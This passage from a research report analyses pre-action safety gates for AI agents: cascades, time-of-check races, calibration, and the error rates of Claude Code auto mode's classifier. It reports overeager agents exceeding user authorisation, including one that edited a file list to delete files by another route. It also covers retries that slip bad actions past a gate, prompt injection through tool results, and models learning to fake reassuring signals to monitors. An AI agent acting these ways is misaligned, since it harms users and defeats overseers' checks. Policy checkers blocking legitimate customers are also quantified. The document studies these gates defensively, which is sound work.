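Reading the agent's belief early leaves time to check it before the agent acts. A probe at the end of the prompt could show that the agent believes the connection leads to the test copy, and the gate could query the server while the model is still writing. But the agent's belief may change as it reasons, since in the maze experiments the preferred move typically settled only about halfway through the trace. At the end of the prompt, the model also hasn't written the command's arguments, so it is too early to determine whether the agent will write `--apply` or ask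 for a harmless preview.

A readout at the end of the call can take the finished arguments into account, but a slow check that starts then adds its full running time to the step. Late checks can also be inaccurate. Two of the robot guards examined each action just before execution. One failed to intervene in 80% of attacks, while the other failed in only 7% but blocked 91% of harmless instructions.

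A gate can start slow reads early and leave a quick comparison for the end. For example, it could query the server as soon as the agent opens a migration script, then use code to compare the result with the finished command.

### Cascades

A cascade runs a fast check on every call and a slow one only on the calls that the fast check can't resolve. If the fast check takes *t*₁, the slow check takes *t*₂, and a fraction *f* of calls need the slow check, the average delay is *t*₁ + *f* *t*₂.

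Sequeira and colleagues built a cascade of checks against prompt injection, in which someone plants text in an email or web page to hijack an agent. A small classifier examines the sequence of calls and the source of each argument, such as the user's request or an email, then allows the action, blocks it or passes it on. A second check uses a list of known values from trusted sources to decide a few more cases, and a model judge decides the remaining 3.1% of actions. An average task has two actions, so the judge adds about 0.07 seconds per task, compared with 2.4 seconds if it judged every action.

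Despite the saving, the cascade was nearly as accurate as the judge alone in this test. It blocked 96.8% of attacks and let 96.4% of legitimate tasks through, compared with 95.4% and 98.0% for the judge alone.

However, the second stage can't catch the first stage's misses, because it never receives those calls. Suppose 100 writes rest on a false premise. The first stage blocks 60, allows 10 and sends 30 to the second stage, which misses 6. The cascade then misses 16 writes in total, and it would still miss 10 if the second stage were perfect.

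The first stage could miss far more when a call rests on a false premise. Sequeira and colleagues' classifier flags arguments from suspicious sources and unfamiliar patterns of calls. The migration agent relied on a configuration file, as agents probably did in many sound migrations, so a similar classifier would be unlikely to pass the call on. Their classifier also depended on data similar to its training data. When they tested the cascade on tasks from two other collections without retraining it, only 64.4% of legitimate tasks got through.

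A belief check could instead select calls by what is at stake. If 2% of calls are irreversible writes and each gets the 12-second check, the average delay is 0.24 seconds per call. The first stage then only has to recognise irreversible writes, which is easier than recognising false beliefs, although a general tool like `run_command` makes those writes harder to recognise.

### Can a second model serve as the gate?

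Besanson argues that a check should take no longer than a tool call, and describes one that needs another language model call as "structurally suspect". The second call can double the time the step takes, and it introduces the same unpredictability that the gate is supposed to limit. Besanson recommends turning the model's judgement into a fixed rule or classifier in advance. Taneja and Weber, whose company develops a rule-based gate, add that an attacker could write text to persuade a model, and that an auditor can replay a rule's decision without running a model.

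Some evidence supports the worry about unpredictability. With a carefully adjusted prompt, Sequeira and colleagues' judge blocked 95.4% of attacks and let through 98.0% of legitimate tasks. Those figures fell to 75.5% and 82.0% with a basic prompt.

The objection about time is weaker. The small language models that Chen and colleagues measured added 4% to 42% to the time a step takes, rather than doubling it, and a cascade can reserve larger models for a few calls. Waiting 12 seconds is also acceptable if the alternative is restoring a database.

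A predictable check can also be wrong. A rule that examines only the form of `migrate --apply` will allow it on the live database every time. A gate can limit the model to choosing which facts to look up, while code blocks the migration if the server's name is on a list of live servers. The model's unpredictability would then affect which premises the gate tests, but not the rule it applies to the results.

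Besanson's argument is therefore convincing for premises that a company can write down in advance. But the company has no rule to run for a premise that nobody has listed, and a model may be the only practical way to find it before an irreversible action.

### When a check runs out of time

Builders have to decide what happens if a check doesn't finish in time. Khatri's library lets them set a time limit, 250 ms in one example, and choose whether the request continues or stops when the limit is reached. Khatri recommends continuing for quality monitors and stopping for safety checks. A migration that can wait should stop if its check doesn't finish.

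Asking a person usually takes longest, and the wait can grow suddenly. Besanson treats requests for approval as a queue. For one reviewer who can handle *μ* requests an hour, with *λ* arriving at random, the average wait before the reviewer starts on a request is

*W* = (*λ* / *μ*) / (*μ* − *λ*).

If the reviewer can handle 12 requests an hour, the average wait is 5 minutes when 6 arrive each hour and 55 minutes when 11 do. A gate that escalates a little more often can therefore cause much longer delays. Besanson's design blocks the action if nobody answers in time. In an example about purchase orders, the limit is ten minutes.

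### Changes between check and execution

A fact can be true when the gate checks it and false when the command runs. Computer scientists call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. In the migration, the gate might correctly find that the connection leads to the test copy, but a colleague might switch the connection just before the command runs.

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, studied this problem in agents that use web browsers. Let Bind(*a*, *s*) be whatever action *a* refers to when the environment is in state *s*. The action hits the wrong target if

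Bind(*a*, *s*₁) ≠ Bind(*a*, *s*₂),

where *s*₁ is the state at the check and *s*₂ the state at execution. On the Forbes home page, for instance, an advertisement can load while an agent is planning, so that its click lands on the advertisement. The researchers tested ten open-source browser agents and found such errors to be widespread. A premise can also become false while the target stays the same, as when a price rises above the user's limit or someone deletes the backup.

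Longer delays make such changes more likely. If the changes happen at random at an average rate *r*, the chance of at least one during a delay of length *w* is 1 − exp(−*rw*). Suppose colleagues switch the connection on average once per eight-hour working day. The chance of a switch is about 0.04% during a 12-second check, but 22% during a two-hour wait for approval. The gate should therefore check the connection again after an approval.

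Jiang, Liu and colleagues propose a similar re-check. Their system records changes to the page while the model plans, examines the record just before the action, and cancels the action if a change could affect it. This shortens the risky period from seconds to about a tenth of a second.

*Mind the Gap: Time-of-Check to Time-of-Use Vulnerabilities in LLM-Enabled Agents* (2025) built a test from tasks where an agent reads something and later relies on it. According to the survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), the test has 66 tasks. Combining rewritten prompts, monitoring for changes and merged tools lowered the share of runs with a time-of-check to time-of-use vulnerability from 12% to 8%.

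A re-check still leaves a short gap before the action. A conditional write closes this gap by making the check part of the action, so the system makes the change only if a stated condition holds at that moment. For example, a payment service could reject a $40 charge if the guest no longer owes that amount. The `--expect-server` argument works this way if the migration program checks the server's name over the same connection it then uses to make the changes.

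Operating systems use a related remedy, in which a program can open a file once and keep using the open file instead of looking up its name again, since someone may have pointed that name at a different file. Similarly, the gate could open a database connection, verify the server's name and run the migration over that same connection. A colleague's later change to the settings would then not affect the migration.

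A conditional write covers only facts that the system making the change can test, and a database usually can't guarantee that a backup elsewhere will survive. Reversible staging reduces the need for that guarantee. The script could build the merged table next to the old ones and rename the old ones, and a separate step could delete them a week later, after another check. A payment could wait in a queue for an hour in case a guest's cancellation arrives. A program that still needs the old tables will fail when the script renames them, but restoring the old names would get it running again.

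## How accurate must a gate be to do more good than harm?

A gate lets some bad writes through and blocks some sound ones. Whether it's worth having depends on how often it makes each kind of mistake, how harmful each kind is, and how often agents act on false premises.

### The blocking rule

Let *p* be the probability that the premise is false, *L* the loss if the gate passes a bad action, and *C* the cost of blocking a sound one. Passing the action has an expected cost of *pL*, and blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*. Blocking is therefore cheaper when *pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or

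*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*).

In the earlier regret example, running the migration on the test copy was worth 10 and asking the user was worth 6, so stopping a sound migration to ask loses 4. Running it on the live database was worth −90, so failing to stop it loses 96. The threshold is therefore 4 / (4 + 96) = 4%, which matches the earlier result that the agent should be at least 96% sure. If the agent could easily undo the write, *L* might be only 4, and the threshold would be 50%. A gate that uses the same threshold for every write will be too lax with deletions or too strict with other writes.

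The rule assumes that stopping a bad action has no downside. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) instead counts the person's time for every escalation, whether or not the agent was wrong, which makes the threshold *C* / *L*. If an error is four times as bad as asking, the threshold is 25% instead of 20%. The two rules give almost the same threshold when *L* is much larger than *C*.

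### Why the score must be calibrated

The rule needs a calibrated probability because an overconfident agent's ratings could lead the gate to run the migration, as shown earlier. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that a consistent bias in the estimates raises the expected loss, and that a larger bias raises it more.

They also had eight models predict human decisions, such as whether a hotel guest would cancel, and then choose between acting on the prediction and escalating. They inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it escalated. The models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. GPT-5-mini seemed well calibrated on average, with an estimated accuracy of 80% and an actual accuracy of 78%. But in individual conditions its estimate ranged from 38 points too low to 27 points too high. Builders should therefore check a gate's calibration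 separately for migrations, payments and other kinds of write.

A common way to recalibrate scores is isotonic regression, which fits a step function that never decreases from raw scores to observed error rates. *UCCI* (2026) uses it to decide when a small model should pass a question to a larger one, and proves that a threshold on the calibrated probability is the cheapest policy under certain assumptions. One assumption is that the fallback is equally accurate whichever cases reach it, which may not hold for a tired human reviewer. Halving the paper's bound on calibration error also takes eight times as many labelled examples, and a company may have few examples of writes based on false premises.

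AUROC can't replace calibration because it depends only on the order of the scores. In the invented table of 40 bad and 960 sound writes from the start of this report, the AUROC was about 0.88. Multiplying the number of sound writes in every row by ten leaves the AUROC unchanged, but a high score now means something very different:

| Suspicion score | False premises, original table | False premises, ten times as many sound writes |
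|---|---|---|
| High | 33% | 4.8% |
| Medium | 5.9% | 0.6% |
| Low | 0.6% | 0.06% |

With a threshold of 4%, the gate should block high and medium scores in the first case but only high scores in the second. Calibration also has to be repeated when the model changes. Training a model against a readout can make the readout less reliable, because the model may learn to produce reassuring signals instead of correct beliefs.

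It seems best to have a model estimate the probability and let ordinary code apply the threshold. When DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told Qwen3.5-9B that an error was four times as bad as escalating, its share of correct choices rose only from 62.0% to 63.9%. It reached 78.8% when the model could also reason first. Vatsa and Eiers (2026) report a similar result in *Bellman Language Models*, using a simulated coding task with known probabilities. A standard algorithm made decisions as good with a language model's probability estimates as with the true probabilities, but the model did worse when it chose the actions itself.

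### When false premises are rare

Suppose agents propose 1,000 writes, of which 20 rest on false premises. A gate that catches 80% of the bad writes and blocks 5% of the sound ones stops 16 bad writes and 49 sound ones, so about three quarters of its blocks are mistakes. It still does more good than harm if 16*L* > 49*C*, where *L* is the harm from a bad write and *C* is the harm from a false block. A bad write must therefore do more than about three times as much harm as a false block.

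In general, let π be the share of writes that rest on false premises, *r* the share of those that the gate catches, and *f* its false-block rate. The gate is worthwhile if

*L* / *C* > (1 − π) *f* / (π *r*).

With the same gate, the required ratio depends heavily on how common false premises are:

| Writes on false premises | A bad write must cost at least |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6 times a false block |
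| 2% | 3.1 times a false block |
| 0.1% | 62 times a false block |

The time spent checking also counts. If each of the 1,000 writes waits 12 seconds for the slowest check described earlier, the delays total 200 minutes. If each of the 49 false blocks adds another five minutes, that is 245 more. The total is 445 minutes to stop 16 bad writes, or about 28 minutes each. That is little time to spend preventing the deletion of a customer database, but a lot to spend preventing a wrong calendar entry.

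### Many writes in one session

Small error rates add up over a long session. If a gate has a false-block rate of *f* and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false block in *n* sound writes is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Over 50 sound writes, a rate of 0.4% gives an 18% chance and an expected 0.2 false blocks, while a rate of 5% gives a 92% chance and an expected 2.5.

In practice, the errors are probably not independent. A gate that wrongly blocks one migration will probably block the next one too. The average number of false blocks would stay the same, but many sessions would run without interruption while a few would be blocked repeatedly.

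Retries also give a bad action more chances to get past the gate. An agent that sincerely believes it is on the test copy has good reason to try again after being blocked. If a gate misses 17% of bad actions and the agent tries three versions of the same one, the chance that at least one gets through is 43%, again assuming independence.

### Auto mode in Claude Code

One widely used gate is auto mode in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, where a classifier reviews the agent's actions. According to Anthropic's documentation page *Permission modes*, auto mode is now the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor.

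Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a two-stage classifier. Read actions and file edits inside the project skip it, but most other actions, including shell commands, go through it. The first stage is instructed to lean toward blocking and answers with a single token, yes or no. If it flags the action, the second stage reasons in writing about the same input. Anthropic tested the stages on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees' agents, 52 real cases where an overeager agent had exceeded what the user authorised while trying to help, and 1,000 generated attempts to leak data.

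| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Sound calls blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data leaks missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes almost all false blocks but lets more bad actions through. If these rates applied to the 1,000 writes above, using both stages would be better than using the first alone unless a missed bad write did more than about 38 times as much harm as a false block. The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 cases, so it is compatible with a true rate of roughly 9% to 30%.

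Evidence from customers is harder to interpret. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article on Anthropic's website, reports that about 10% of one team's sessions at the software company Gusto included a block, and treats this as evidence that the classifier is useful. At a false-block rate of 0.4%, however, a session of 26 calls, all of them sound, would have a 10% chance of including a block.

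### Which mistaken beliefs can auto mode catch?

Auto mode's classifier judges whether an action is risky and whether the user authorised it. Anthropic says it is tuned for threats that include honest mistakes, such as an agent thinking a shared resource exists only for testing. But the classifier catches these mistakes by judging the action, without comparing the agent's belief with the facts.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, apart from simple lookups. It doesn't receive what the agent writes or what the tools return. Anthropic removes the agent's text so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. It removes the tool results because they may contain planted instructions. When Anthropic included both, the classifier did worse on the overeager actions. But without them, the classifier can't trace a value to its source. If the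 agent cancels a job whose number the user never mentioned, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked the number up or invented it.

Auto mode can catch a mistaken belief about permission or ownership when the user's messages don't support the action. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user says "cancel my job" and the agent picks the job with the most similar name. Auto mode blocks this because the user didn't name that job and it might belong to someone else. Most of the misses Anthropic examined were also about permission. The classifier recognised the danger but treated a vague instruction, such as "Clean up the PR", as consent to overwrite shared code. The documentation now requires an approval to name what makes the action dangerous, such as the branch to overwrite.

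A false belief about the state of the environment is harder to catch. Auto mode blocks migrations of production databases by default, but `migrate --apply` doesn't show which database it will change. The classifier doesn't receive the configuration file's contents or the server's name from an earlier result. If the user asked to migrate the test copy, the command seems to match the request. The classifier would have more evidence if the command contained the production database's address, as it did in the Prisma accident.

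Anthropic has worked around this for some premises. The classifier receives the state of the code repository before a command that could discard unsaved work. It also blocks a forced deletion of a whole folder if the command names the folder only through a variable whose value the classifier can't see. The agent can then retry with the actual path written out, which makes the premise visible. The classifier also reads notes that a company attaches to tool results. A note with the connected server's name, taken from a fresh query, might be enough for auto mode to catch the migration.

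### The same gate on harder requests

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li et al., 2026) tested auto mode on requests that were honest but ambiguous. For example, a user might ask the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" when the same queue holds similar jobs belonging to other people. The agent attempted 253 changes in 128 tasks. The classifier reviewed 160 of them, missing 70.3% of the unsafe ones and blocking 31.9% of the safe ones. The other 93 were file edits, which skip the classifier. Sometimes the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting stored files, so it edited the list of files instead, which had the same effect.

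The researchers tested an early version of auto mode and deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets close together. Their results don't contradict Anthropic's, but they show that a gate's error rates depend on the work it reviews, so a company can't assume that error rates of 0.4% and 17% will hold for its own migrations.

The gate stopped 27 unsafe actions and 22 safe ones, so even with these error rates it does more good than harm if an unsafe action is at least 0.8 times as harmful as blocking a safe one. This threshold is low because more than half of the reviewed actions were unsafe. But the gate only slightly increased the share of tasks that the agent completed safely, from 29.7% to 32.8%.

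### Comparison with human approval

Human approval is the main alternative to an automated gate. In the test described earlier, paid testers caught far fewer dangerous commands than auto mode did. Anthropic reports that the testers caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed the same.

The testers also caught little that the classifier missed. Auto mode missed 116 of the 1,053 commands, and the testers caught six of those. On these figures, a company that added routine human approval after the classifier would catch about 5% of what the classifier missed.

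People review more carefully when they have something substantial to judge. Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. An engineer at Gusto whom Vorwerck interviewed leaves auto mode when working on production infrastructure and verifies each call by hand. Checking by hand probably works better here than routine approval does because it happens rarely and the engineer expects danger.

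Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the controlled test because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work.

### False blocks by policy checkers

*TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much two gates harmed honest users. Language model agents handled customer service for a shop, and simulated customers either made legitimate requests or tried to talk the agent into breaking the shop's rules. One gate, Tool-Guard, is ordinary code that checks a proposed change against the shop's policy, the current database and earlier tool results. The other, Policy-Guard, is a language model that also reads the conversation and has a checklist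 for each tool.

The results for 1,242 conversations with legitimate requests, pooled over six models, were:

| | Tool-Guard | Policy-Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with at least one block | 2.6% | 24.7% |
| Blocked calls that were not authorised | 32 | 52 |
| Authorised calls delayed, then passed | 0 | 175 |
| Authorised calls never passed | 0 | 147 |

Every block by Tool-Guard was correct. Policy-Guard often held an authorised call until the agent completed a step such as getting the customer's confirmation, which may be a reasonable delay. But the 147 calls it never approved occurred in 101 conversations, and the agent failed to complete the request in 100 of those.

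Policy-Guard was slightly better than Tool-Guard at stopping attacks. A forbidden or unauthorised change occurred in 6.6% of attacks with Policy-Guard, 8.4% with Tool-Guard and 17.3% with no gate. Whether that improvement justifies the extra false blocks depends on how common attacks are. If 1% of 100,000 conversations were attacks, Policy-Guard would prevent about 18 more harmful changes than Tool-Guard, but about 9,600 more honest customers would not get what they asked for. Policy-Guard would then be the better choice only if a harmful change were over 500 times as bad as a failed request.

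The checklist contributed to the false blocks. In a test with Claude Opus 4.8, Policy-Guard blocked something in 15.5% of legitimate conversations with the checklist and 4.8% without it. Removing the checklist raised the share of attacks that the agent handled badly only from 25.3% to 26.5%. This suggests that a belief check risks blocking legitimate actions if every write must satisfy a long list of premises. False blocks matter less where the agent only has to write another draft after a rejection. In AppWorld, for example, BlackSwan rejected more than half of the actions it checked and still completed more tasks.

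### What to do about a doubtful premise

A gate that doubts a premise can do more than pass or block the action. It can also check the premise again, ask the user, or turn the action into one that someone can undo. The migration example can be extended to compare these responses, again with invented values:

- Running the migration is worth 10 on the test copy and −90 on the live database.
- Blocking it and doing nothing else is worth 0.
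- Asking the user is worth 6, if the user always decides correctly.
- Checking again means querying the server, at a cost of 0.1. The answer is wrong 1% of the time. The gate runs the migration if the answer is "test copy" and asks the user otherwise.
- A reversible version keeps the old tables under new names. It is worth 9 on the test copy because of the extra work, and −10 on the live database because someone has to restore the tables.

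The expected values depend on the probability that the connection leads to the live database:

| Response | 1% | 10% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run | 9.0 | 0.0 | −40.0 |
| Block | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Ask the user | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Check again | 9.8 | 9.4 | 7.4 |
| Make it reversible | 8.8 | 7.1 | −0.5 |

Checking again is best in all three cases because the query is quick and reliable. If no query can settle the premise, the best response depends on the probability that the premise is false. Running the migration is best below about 1%, running the reversible version is best between about 1% and 16%, and asking the user is best above that. An error in the estimated probability therefore matters only if it moves the estimate across one of these boundaries.

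Checking once and then asking a person may be hard to improve on. Vatsa and Eiers calculated a policy for handling failed software tests at Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, where each failure could be a real fault or a random glitch. The policy could rerun the test, pay for a language model to read the error messages, undo the change or ask a person. It cost about as much as a fixed rule that reran the test once and then asked a person.

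Asking is less valuable if the person often gets it wrong. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) derives a rule for this. When an agent has no further work to do before acting, it should ask if its probability of being right is below

*q* − γ / *L*,

where *q* is the probability that the helper gets it right, γ the cost of asking and *L* the loss from an error. With γ = 4 and *L* = 100, the difference between running the migration on the two databases, the agent should ask a perfect helper whenever it is less than 96% sure. If the helper is right only 90% of the time, the threshold falls to 86%. A gate should therefore send careless reviewers fewer questions, and each question should contain the evidence, such as the name of the connected server.

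Blocking is most useful when it leads the agent to a better action. When auto mode blocks an action, it gives the agent a reason and lets it look for another way, so a false block usually leads to one retry. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, an interactive session goes back to asking the user. In most sessions, however, the reason is only the name of the rule the action broke. That may be enough for an overeager agent to look for a safer route, but the migration agent needs the server's name.
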